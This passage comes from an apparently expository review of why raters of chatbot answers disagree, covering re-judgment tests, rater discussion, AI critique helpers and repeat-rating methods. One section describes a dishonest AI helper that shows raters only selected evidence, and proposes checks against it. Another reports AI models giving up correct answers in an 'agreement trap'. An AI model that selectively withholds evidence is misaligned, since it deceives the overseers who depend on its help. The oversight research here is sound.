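The machine's stricter threshold explains much of the gap. People accepted 659 items on the image-based list and the machine accepted 529. This difference of 130 accounts for most of the 210 disagreements, by the identity Lin used for depression ratings. The three models also differed from one another. Across all the study's images, one accepted 37% of the image-based evidence, while the other two accepted 69% and 72%.

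Some models may still have rejected a detail because they missed it. Each model had to check both that the detail was visible in the image and that it supported the value. A model that can't find the teacher leaning forward has missed evidence, while one that detects the posture but doesn't count it as an expression of equality has interpreted the evidence differently. The counts combine these two kinds of rejection, but a developer could record the two checks separately.

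Evidence left off the list is closer to what Ines missed. People added 17 items that no model had proposed. They also seem to have relied on the lists. When they judged how the images portrayed attitudes to uncertainty, they found support for a value in 33 of 120 judgments with the image-based list, but in only 16 with the other. The images were the same, and people could add their own evidence both times.

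### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

People can sincerely explain a choice with reasons that played no part in it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When explaining their choice, none of them mentioned position, and they cited differences between the pairs that didn't exist.

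Wu tested whether something similar happens in preference rating. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a page showed the chosen answer and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. The workers failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps.

| What the worker wrote about | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 |
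| Details of the answer they had chosen | 69 |
| Details of the rejected answer on the screen | 42 |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 |

The 42 reasons about the rejected answer can't have motivated the choice. One worker praised a wrong answer about the morning star for its "specific and accurate information", just after picking the other answer.

The result is better than the 91% failure rate suggests. When workers didn't report a swap but gave a specific reason for their choice, 62% of those reasons still matched the answer they had actually chosen. Some workers probably sensed that something was wrong and didn't mention it. The page also hid the other answer, which made it natural to write about the one they could see. Raters who can see both answers while explaining their choice may well do better.

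AI raters have a related problem. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, but 52% of the time when only its verdict remained. Six models almost always detected the error in both cases.

So a comment from Ruth about the dose doesn't prove that she considered it before voting. She may have noticed it only while looking for something to write. But if she can still change her vote and doesn't, missing the dose no longer explains her vote well. Her motive is harder to establish, because she may have liked the blunt tone, as Ines did, and thought of the argument about adults' freedom afterwards.

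Vague reasons are also a practical problem, because a developer can't tell from them what the rater read. More than a third of the workers' comments after a swap were as general as "Good response. I like it."

### The cost of collecting reasons

Each VariErr rater spent about 26 hours labeling and explaining the 500 items, then about 15 hours judging the explanations. The four raters spent about 164 hours in total, or about 20 minutes per item and well over an hour for each error they found. Weber-Genzel and colleagues don't report how long labeling takes without explanations, so it's unclear how much of the 26 hours went to writing explanations.

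Nvidia already collects short explanations, but having four raters judge one another's explanations for all 40,000 comparisons would take another 4,800 hours at VariErr's pace. It would probably take longer, because chatbot answers are much longer than the sentences in VariErr.

ToxiREX analyzed only a limited subset of its disagreements to save time. A developer could likewise ask for a second round only when raters disagree. That would reduce the work considerably, but it would skip the items on which raters agreed because they all missed the same fault.

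## Pointing out the evidence and asking again

The most direct way to find out whether Ines voted as she did because she missed the unsafe dose is to show her the sentence and ask her to vote again. The re-judgment test does this with many raters and a control group, and measures how much of their disagreement disappears.

### How the test works

Each rater first judges the item alone and records a verdict that no other rater sees. The developer then shows her the decisive passage in its original wording, with a neutral instruction such as "Please read this part of answer A." The developer doesn't tell her who cited the passage, how others voted, or whether the passage counts for or against the answer. She votes again in private and may keep her first verdict.

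Raters in a randomly chosen control group go through the same steps with an irrelevant passage, such as A's advice on stretching. This group shows how often verdicts change just because people are asked twice. A rater may correct a wrong click, for example, or suspect that the developer disliked her first vote. Some control raters will also find the dose on their second look, so the comparison slightly understates the effect of missed evidence.

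It helps to ask raters for a short reason after the second vote. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a dataset of Arabic posts about anxiety, two reviewers re-examined 489 posts that had divided the original raters. They sided with one rater 164 times, with the other 245 times, and with neither 80 times. But they recorded no reasons, so nobody can tell whether the overruled raters had overlooked something or had interpreted the categories differently. The reviewers also changed 120 of the 511 labels the raters had agreed on, which suggests a developer should test some unanimous items too.

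### Working out the shares

Suppose a developer looks at pairs of raters who judged the same item, and gets these results:

| Passage shown | Pairs that disagreed before | Pairs that disagreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 40% | 34% |
| Decisive | 40% | 14% |

Asking raters to look again reduces disagreement by 6 percentage points on its own. Also showing them the decisive passage reduces it by 26 points in total, so the evidence accounts for 20 of those points. The remaining 14 points are about a third of the original disagreement.

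Those 14 points are an upper bound on value differences, because disagreements that come from unclear guidelines, unsettled opinions or a lack of knowledge can also remain after raters see the evidence. A rater may also have missed a second passage that nobody pointed out, or may stick to her first verdict to avoid looking careless. However, the bound holds only if raters vote honestly both times. If Ruth gives in to Paul to end the argument, their value difference is not counted.

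The estimates also need a fair number of items. With 200 pairs in each group, each judging a separate item, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points for the effect of the evidence and 5 points for the remainder. With 50 pairs in each group, both margins double.

Changes in opposite directions can also offset each other in the total. Before the test, Ines and Ruth prefer answer A and Paul prefers B, so two of the three pairs disagree. If Ines switches to B after reading the dose, she agrees with Paul but disagrees with Ruth. Two of the three pairs still disagree, even though the majority has switched from A to B. In the larger example, the fall from 40% to 14% could consist of 30 points of disagreement resolved and 4 points of new disagreement created. The developer therefore needs to track each rater's verdicts as well as the total.

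### Doctors who read other people's comments

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) ran a similar test on chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. They selected 834 passages, nearly all because earlier raters had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5 about whether the passage contained an error. Doctors judged each passage alone, then read the comments from the earlier raters and GPT-5 and judged it again.

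In 22% of their judgments, the doctors initially found no error. After reading the comments, they changed about a third of these to an error, usually a minor one. In another 12%, they first said they would need to do some research. After reading the comments, they decided that all but two of these passages contained an error.

Many of the doctors had probably missed something, but the experiment can't show how many. The comments gave a verdict along with the evidence, and there was no control group with irrelevant comments. A passage also counts as faulty if the doctor found an error in either round, so the final labels reflect changes in only one direction. Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling but incorrect comment could sway a doctor. The doctors who wanted to do research seem especially vulnerable, since they had just said they didn't know enough to judge.

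Some disagreement remained after the comments. Pairs of doctors reviewing the same passage reached different final verdicts in 22 of 114 cases, or 19%. Pairs of fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence as well as read the comments, disagreed in 66 of 203, or 33%. These differences include simple slips and gaps in knowledge, which the researchers say they can't separate from true disagreement.

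### Letting raters argue

Raters in a discussion point out evidence to one another, but they also exchange opinions and arguments. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had 316 online workers discuss two kinds of question. Some decided whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. Others used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

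The workers first chose their labels alone and highlighted their evidence. The researchers then put them into groups of three with one dissenter, although some groups shrank to two people with opposing views. After two rounds of text chat under pseudonyms, each worker voted again in private. They could keep their label, switch, or call the case "irresolvable".

Two smaller groups did not discuss their labels. The 24 workers in one group only reconsidered them, while the 26 in the other also saw who had agreed and disagreed with them. On 25 sentences with known answers, only discussion significantly improved accuracy. Reconsidering labels or seeing how others voted may therefore do little to correct mistakes, though the groups may have been too small to reveal a modest effect.

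Discussion groups were less likely to reach agreement when members blamed their disagreement on a vague definition, contradictory evidence or the subjectivity of the case. If all members called a case subjective, the odds of agreement were about 88% lower than if none did. This fits the idea that some disagreements are not caused by missed evidence. But members gave these explanations after their final vote, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree.

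Workers could also attribute disagreement to details that other people might easily miss, which is the explanation closest to missed evidence. Whether they gave this explanation did not help predict whether a group would agree. The overlap between the words that the opposing sides had highlighted beforehand did not help either, which is another reason not to diagnose a disagreement from shared highlights alone.

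*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) compared live discussion with a single written argument, using 23 difficult sentences about where people lived. In the discussions, pairs of workers with opposing answers chatted until they agreed or gave up. In the written version, a worker read one justification for the opposite answer and could then reconsider. Discussion raised average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, and the written argument by 6.8. In a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, the accuracy of 12 workers rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion.

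Simple conformity is unlikely to explain these gains. On a yes-or-no question, a worker who gives in at random is as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, so average accuracy would stay the same. Accuracy would rise only if people with wrong answers gave in more often, perhaps because they were less sure.

The transcripts show less about what workers had missed. In the sentence task, the researchers attributed 79% of changed answers to a convincing argument, 18% to a better understanding of the rules and 3% to agreement on what something in the question meant. A worker making a "convincing argument" could have been pointing out an overlooked word or just defending one reading of the sentence. Discussion also took 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 for reading an argument and reconsidering. And since both tasks had right answers, the experiment can't show what discussion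 would do for Paul and Ruth.

### Unsure raters and opposed raters

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried to identify which remedy an item needed before anyone judged it again. They asked raters to mark a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity, or how unsure individual raters are. Their measure of disagreement depends on how little the ranges overlap, after adjusting for chance.

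Suppose one rater marks 0.2 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another marks 0.4 to 0.8. Each range covers half of the other. By the researchers' formula, a range 0.4 wide would cover 40% of another by chance, so the raters agree slightly more than chance. If they instead mark 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.9, each is quite sure and they disagree completely.

Chen and Zhang tested two remedies on 50 online comments, which workers rated for toxicity, and 50 word pairs, which they rated for similarity. For ambiguous items, the remedy was more context, such as the earlier comment that an online comment replied to. For items with high disagreement, a separate group of workers discussed the item and wrote a guideline for future raters.

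| Items and remedy | Measure | Online comments | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most ambiguous tenth, with context | Ambiguity | −25.7% | −21.4% |
| Tenth with most disagreement, with guidelines | Disagreement | −11.2% | −22.2% |

Each tenth contained only five items. Extreme scores also tend to become less extreme on a second measurement, but this can't easily explain the whole effect, because the other remedy produced no significant improvement on the same items. New workers did the second set of ratings, so nobody had a first verdict to defend, but the experiment also didn't observe anyone changing their mind.

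When the researchers added context to every item, average disagreement rose by about 2% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments. Neither increase was statistically significant, but a rise would make sense if context showed people something they valued differently. In a simulation that chose a remedy for each of the most uncertain items, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, though not significantly.

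This method has the same weakness as confidence ratings. Ines would mark a narrow range, so her conflict with Paul would lead to a discussion of the guidelines, which might bring up the dose only by chance. Guidelines also resolve disagreement differently from evidence. One new guideline was that statements about policies rather than people don't count as toxic. That may make future ratings more consistent, but it is a decision about what to count, and a rater who disagrees with it hasn't necessarily overlooked anything.

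### AI help in finding the passage

Someone has to find a decisive passage before it can be pointed out to raters. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues introduced CriticGPT, a model that looks for mistakes in code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the AI alone. More comprehensive critiques also contained more invented problems.

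More recent models can find a lot that people miss. In the medical experiment, an earlier rater typically caught 21% of the errors in a reference set that relied on the doctors' verdicts, and GPT-5 caught 71%. The comparison favors GPT-5 because its findings helped determine which passages the doctors reviewed. But when Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again without adding its new findings to the review, it still caught about 67%. GPT-5 also missed some errors that human raters had found, so a developer would do better to collect passages from both the model and human raters.

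Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much of an AI's work to show people. Their AI searched the web to check sentences that Google's Gemini models had written. The researchers focused on 280 sentences the AI was unsure about. Different groups of raters saw different combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

With only the search results and quotations, raters were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When its verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than raters without help when it was wrong.

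This is good evidence for showing a passage without a verdict, but in a later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped significantly. In that round, showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than giving them no help at all.

### Two AI models that look for the crux

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues describe a protocol in which AI models resolve their own disagreements. Two models start with different answers to a difficult question. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which they differ. It then updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. The models stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

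The researchers compared this with debate, in which each model must defend its original answer throughout. They used 620 multiple-choice questions at graduate level or above, on which two models had disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were small AI models, not people.

| Method | Average accuracy of the final answer |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
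| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger of the two models, with no judge | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, and its advantage was clearest when the judge was weak. Still, a developer who knew which model was generally stronger could have done slightly better by accepting all of that model's answers.

The models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted that agreement in 605 of 607 cases. Its final answers were right only about 63% of the time, so the models must have agreed on a wrong answer for roughly a third of the questions. In each of those cases, one model had started with the right answer and given it up. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". It is a serious problem for anyone who treats the end of a disagreement as proof that somebody noticed a mistake. The models in the experiment,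 such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind the best current ones, so the error rate may have changed.

### Insight, or giving in?

The same problem can arise with people. A rater may change her verdict because she wants to fit in, trusts whoever pointed out the passage, or was persuaded by somebody who argued well. The test will then count the change as a corrected oversight, even though she hadn't overlooked anything.

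Conformity is a risk whenever raters know how others voted. Schaekermann and colleagues checked for it in 136 discussions that began two against one, and found that groups were about as likely to settle on the majority's label as not. But the groups that didn't settle on it include those that never agreed, so the majority could still have won most of the discussions that ended in agreement. A more reassuring finding is that groups of three had only about half the odds of agreeing that groups of two had. If people simply gave in to majorities, a lone dissenter facing two opponents should have yielded more readily, although getting three people to agree is also harder. The researchers had promised a bonus when everyone in a group gave the correct answer, which gave workers some reason to seek agreement. Private votes, hidden totals and equal pay for raters who keep their verdicts would reduce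 the pressure to conform.

Deference is the tendency to trust an expert or an AI without checking. Hiding the source of the passage and leaving out any verdict help prevent it, but the highlighting itself may suggest that something is wrong. A developer can measure this by highlighting a harmless passage that looks just as important, such as a safe dose in another answer. If many raters turn against that answer too, they are reacting to the highlighting. Offering more than one possible answer may also help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's two leading answers to 122 questions the AI was unsure about. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's preferred answer was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been chance.

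Persuasion is harder to separate from insight, because a good argument often works by drawing attention to evidence. Showing the rater the original wording without an argument removes most of the opportunity to persuade her. The developer can also ask her to explain in her own words what the passage means, and later give her a new answer with a similar fault, which she should be more likely to catch if she understood why the dose mattered. Chen, Bragg and colleagues tried something similar at the end of their experiment. On new sentences, workers who had discussed earlier ones were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 66.7% for those who had seen no arguments, but a difference that size could easily have been chance.

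Showing a rater the passage alone won't help if she doesn't know that the dose is unsafe. The developer can give her the official maximum dose in a separate step and ask for a third verdict. If she changes her mind only then, she lacked knowledge and hadn't simply failed to notice the dose.

### When the helper leaves things out

All these precautions can fail if the person or AI that picks the passages is selective. Suppose answer B also has a serious fault. It tells the reader to ignore numbness in both legs, which can signal an emergency. If all raters saw both faults, 60% would think the dose was worse and pick B, while 40% would think the advice about numbness was worse and pick A. Two randomly chosen raters would then disagree 48% of the time.

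Now suppose most raters have missed both faults, and a helper points out only the dose. Nearly everyone then picks B, and the developer may conclude that missed evidence caused all the disagreement and that the raters share the same values. The result is misleading even though every rater voted privately, nobody argued, and the quotation was accurate. The remaining disagreement is an upper bound on value differences only for the evidence that raters have seen.

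The experiments with AI help don't show how well people would cope with a dishonest helper. Jain and colleagues guaranteed that quotations matched the web pages and warned raters that the evidence might be insufficient, but they didn't test a helper that deliberately withheld evidence. Jiang and colleagues assume that their models generally follow instructions and reason honestly, and say that a dishonest model would be a problem for both collaboration and debate.

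A developer can reduce the risk by asking one helper for the strongest passages against A and another for the strongest against B, then showing raters the same number of passages from each in random order. Raters should also be able to read the full answers and add passages of their own. To check the helpers, the developer can plant known faults in both answers and count how many each helper reports. Two helpers built on the same model may miss the same fault, so it's worth having a person or a different model search some of the items independently.

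## Disagreement that remains when everyone has seen the same evidence

In the worked example of the re-judgment test, about a third of the disagreement remained after raters read the decisive passage. Some pairs may still disagree because their values differ, as Paul's and Ruth's do. Others may interpret an unclear task differently or follow different professional standards, which mix values with beliefs about what works. Some raters may have no settled opinion.

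### Ten sources of diverging preferences

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each. HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset, has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. The researchers counted a pair as split if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were split.

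They read samples of the split pairs and found ten sources of disagreement in four classes. A pair can have several sources, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
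| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or nonsense in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences rather than raters' mistakes. This is plausible for one of the paper's examples, in which two people prefer different comic poems about refried beans. But the "errors" in the table are faults in the answers, which raters may either overlook or notice and weigh differently. Ines and Ruth would both fall into the "errors" category.

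The other categories may also include missed evidence, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the raters. Length was the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. A rater who picks the shorter answer may prefer brevity, or she may have stopped reading the longer one before its best part, as the PreferRead recordings suggest people often do. The three researchers who applied the categories to new pairs agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6).

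Zhang and colleagues then trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on MultiPref's majority labels. When no rater had rejected the majority's choice, the answer the model scored higher had an average predicted 79% chance of winning. The figure was 80% on split pairs and 82% on pairs where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. Training on every individual label lowered all three figures to between 66% and 69%. The model became less confident overall, but it was still about as confident on split pairs as on the rest.

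Given one pair that split raters and one with high agreement, a reward model that predicts a range of scores identified the split pair 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model. This could help a developer find contested items, but it wouldn't explain why raters disagree on them.

An AI judge was as decisive as the standard reward model, declaring a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed and 73% of pairs where they largely agreed. When raters disagreed over a pair in which one answer complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who relies on such a judge therefore favors one side of the dispute without having decided to.

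### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Professional training doesn't necessarily make raters agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, addiction and psychosis. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight qualities. The table gives some of their average scores.

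| Quality | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight qualities | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Severity of potential harm (5 = no harm) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |

The raters disagreed most about answers to messages involving hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, and least about those on attention deficit disorder, although the difference was only about 0.14 points on the researchers' measure.

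In interviews afterwards, the three described different clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked of every answer, "could this hurt someone?" and generally passed those that did no harm, even if they offered little therapy. B cared more about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. C stressed that a reply might suit one cultural community and be completely wrong for another.

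These outlooks help explain the dispute over boundaries, the rating for how clearly an answer stated the AI's limits. C gave high marks only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, because the AI can't know how isolated the user is or whom they could turn to. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When A gave an answer a 4 for boundaries, C gave it a 2 in 163 of 170 cases (96%).

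That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 89% of those that A had *not* scored 4. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues describe as raters scoring low when others scored high. But a constant gap in strictness can also make alpha negative. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, they disagree on every item, while randomly pairing their pooled scores would produce disagreement only about half the time. Alpha is then close to −1, even though neither rater ranked any answer above another.

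### Different values or a different reading of the rubric?

Jafari and colleagues call the dispute over boundaries a genuine disagreement about values, but it may instead come from the wording of their scale. The description of a score of 2 begins "No disclaimer" and adds that the answer oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care when needed. An answer that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits part of each description. C may have based the score on the missing statement, and A on the recommendation.

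Splitting the scale into two questions would help separate these explanations. The first would be whether an answer says that it comes from an AI. This is a matter of fact, so A and C should be able to agree on it. The second would be whether every answer *ought* to say so. If they still disagree on the second question, the rubric is no longer a likely cause.

The harm scores are also hard to reconcile with the researchers' account. The researchers take C's high scores to mean that C saw more potential harm, but a 5 on their scale means no foreseeable harm. If C used the scale as written, C thought the answers were less harmful than A did, even though A put safety first.

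Some of the disagreement may come from missing information. Psychiatrist B said they had to imagine who would receive each answer, and that a colleague might imagine someone else. If B pictures an adult with a supportive family and C pictures an isolated teenager, they may give different scores even if they would agree on how to treat each patient. Telling them who the user is could bring their scores closer without changing either psychiatrist's values.

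The study had one person per outlook, so it also can't separate the effect of an outlook from the habits of the person who holds it. It is still good evidence that training and a shared rubric don't guarantee agreement among experts.

### When a habit looks like a principle

Consistent scores can come from missing the same thing every time, so they don't prove a difference in values. Suppose a fourth psychiatrist, Nora, shares A's view that a referral to a doctor is enough. She reads the opening paragraphs of each answer carefully but skips the last lines, where most of the referrals are. She would give nearly every answer a low score for boundaries, just as C did. In an interview, she could explain coherently and sincerely why referrals matter, and add that she was surprised to see so few.

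Showing Nora the last lines would reveal the problem, because she would raise her scores. If she rated the same answers again without having anything pointed out, she would probably skip the same lines and the problem would stay hidden. C was also surprised at how few answers included a reminder. Nothing suggests that C overlooked any, but counting the reminders in the 360 answers would give stronger evidence than the interview.

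A steady gap in strictness can mislead in the same way, since it may reflect skill rather than values, as the pneumonia study showed.

### Ratings with no opinion behind them

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't express a preference. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions often changed almost at random over time. Converse called such answers "non-attitudes". People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases, people form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

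The researchers looked for both in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West was a good role model.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because they could think of no plausible reason to care about the content. They classified 14, including the Kanye West case, as preferences formed on the spot. Four looked like confusion or inattention. In one of these, the chatbot only repeated the user's question, and its reply was scored 47 once and 1 another time, probably because the rater hadn't read it properly the first time.

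These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores had changed. They also inferred people's states of mind from the content. Some of the exchanges came from longer conversations, so what the chatbot had said earlier may have affected the score.

For a second test, the researchers used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. They picked three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 17% of the comparisons, the same person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize a reactor's power while "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

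Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this gap to the wording. But the phrase about shutdown comes at the end of the prompt, and a rater who skipped it could have mistaken the request for ordinary engineering. The prompts may not be quite equivalent either, as raters scored the first one 15 points higher on average. The researchers argue that inattention can't explain everything, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, but Ines would also pass most attention checks.

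### What removing inconsistent raters does

Ghafouri and colleagues divided the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, and simulated votes by panels of five on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. According to their appendix, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing the less consistent raters flipped the verdict on only about 11% of prompts.

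"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning in this test. Nobody rated the same prompt twice. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy, the researchers calculated

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of her scores.

Suppose Vera scores five privacy prompts at 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90 because she sees real differences between them, while Tom gives all five an 85. Both use the full scale on other themes. Both might repeat their scores exactly a month later, but only Vera counts as inconsistent.

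The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Filtering therefore removed the more lenient raters, some of whom may have judged case by case. The result shows that the choice of raters can change safety verdicts, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. A developer who applied such a filter could settle a dispute about values while believing they were only removing noise.

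### What asking twice can separate

Asking a rater the same question twice is a cleaner test of whether she has a settled opinion, and it can distinguish some of the situations that produce the same 55% vote. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who picks one answer over another with probability p will repeat her vote with probability p² + (1 − p)², provided she has forgotten her first vote and judges afresh.

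| Situation behind the 55% vote | Chance that a rater repeats her vote |
|---|---|
| Close call | 50.5% |
| Two camps with strong preferences | 91% |
| Hidden fault that raters miss at random | 50.5% |
| Hidden fault that the same raters always miss | Close to 100% |

Asking raters the same question twice helps distinguish a split between two camps from a close call. The repeat rate is the share of raters who give the same answer both times. If we assume that some raters have firm opinions and the others toss a coin each time, the share with firm opinions is twice the repeat rate minus one. A repeat rate of 80% would mean that 60% have firm opinions.

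But a repeated vote can't distinguish Ruth from Ines if Ines skips the same passage both times. It also can't show whether raters understand the task differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Each rater may apply their own meaning consistently, so the developer has to ask them what they think the word means.

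An unstable vote is also ambiguous. A rater who changes her vote may have clicked the wrong button, read more carefully the second time, or never cared. She may also be torn between two things she cares about. The rater who gave 87 and 54 to the reply about Kanye West may value both balance and directness, and may have had a different one in mind each time. If so, discarding those scores as noise would remove evidence of her ambivalence.

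Raters who remember their first answer to an item can look more settled than they are when the item is repeated. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, preferably with the repeat in a different session. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Repeating 5% would add about $250 to a $5,000 labeling job.

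### Scores and choices produce different disputes

The form of the question can change which items people disagree about. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference dataset, with two people judging each pair. They scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two answers directly, with "no preference" as an option.

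Overall agreement on which answer was better was similar in both formats, with a kappa of 0.38 for separate scores and 0.40 for direct comparisons. But the items raters seriously disagreed about were mostly different in each format. The overlap between the two sets of disputed items was 0.25, where identical sets would score 1 and unrelated sets roughly 0.1 to 0.15. So an item that looks inherently divisive in one format may produce little disagreement in the other.

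People were also inconsistent with themselves, as their separate scores implied the same preference as their direct comparison only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved "no preference" in one format, and people reversed their choice in just 12% of cases. Nobody repeated the same format, so some of the inconsistency may be ordinary changes of mind. Dsouza and Kovatchev also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so people could judge by one standard when scoring and another when comparing.

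A change of format can affect what raters notice as well as what they value. A rater who scores the blunt painkiller answer alone may not think about the dose. She can spot the difference more easily when she sees that answer beside one that gives a lower dose. If her preference then changes, the comparison may have corrected an oversight rather than changed her priorities.

The two datasets in *Diverging Preferences* used different rating formats. MultiPref's raters compared answers directly, while HelpSteer2's scored each answer separately and disagreed on fewer pairs. The datasets also differ in their prompts and raters, so we can't tell whether the format caused the difference.

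### Does background explain the split?

If raters' backgrounds predict their verdicts, the disagreement may come from differing values. Jafari and colleagues cite DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, in which demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement. But *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) reports that using demographic information to model people's labels has had mixed results.

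Their own experiments suggest that predicting a dispute may be easier than predicting who will take which side. Four people had labeled arguments with the values behind them, such as caring or personal security. Models that learned each person's labels and then inferred where people would disagree scored at most 0.36 on a measure where 1 is perfect, below the 0.51 for random guessing. A model trained directly to spot disputed arguments scored 0.80, although it had the advantage of more balanced training data.

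In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that background factors including age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, politics and religion explained almost none of the variation in raters' consistency. By their measure, at least, a developer couldn't screen out inconsistent raters by demographic group.

Even a strong link between background and safety ratings wouldn't prove that raters have different values, because background also affects what people know. Suppose a chatbot's answer contains a phrase that people in one region recognize as a threat and others take for a joke. The two groups will rate the answer differently even if they care equally about threats. Explaining the phrase to everyone and having them rate the answer again would show how much of the gap came from differences in knowledge.

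## What a pipeline should do with each kind of disagreement

When raters disagree, a developer can take the majority label, give some raters more weight, ask raters to look again, keep the whole spread of labels, model each rater separately, or refer the question to whoever sets the policy. Majority voting takes the least work of these. It corrects random mistakes well, because raters rarely make the same one by chance, but it does much worse when most raters miss the same fault.

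### The arithmetic of a lone flag

Suppose five raters independently check an answer with a hidden fault, and each has a 30% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least three of them notice is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163,

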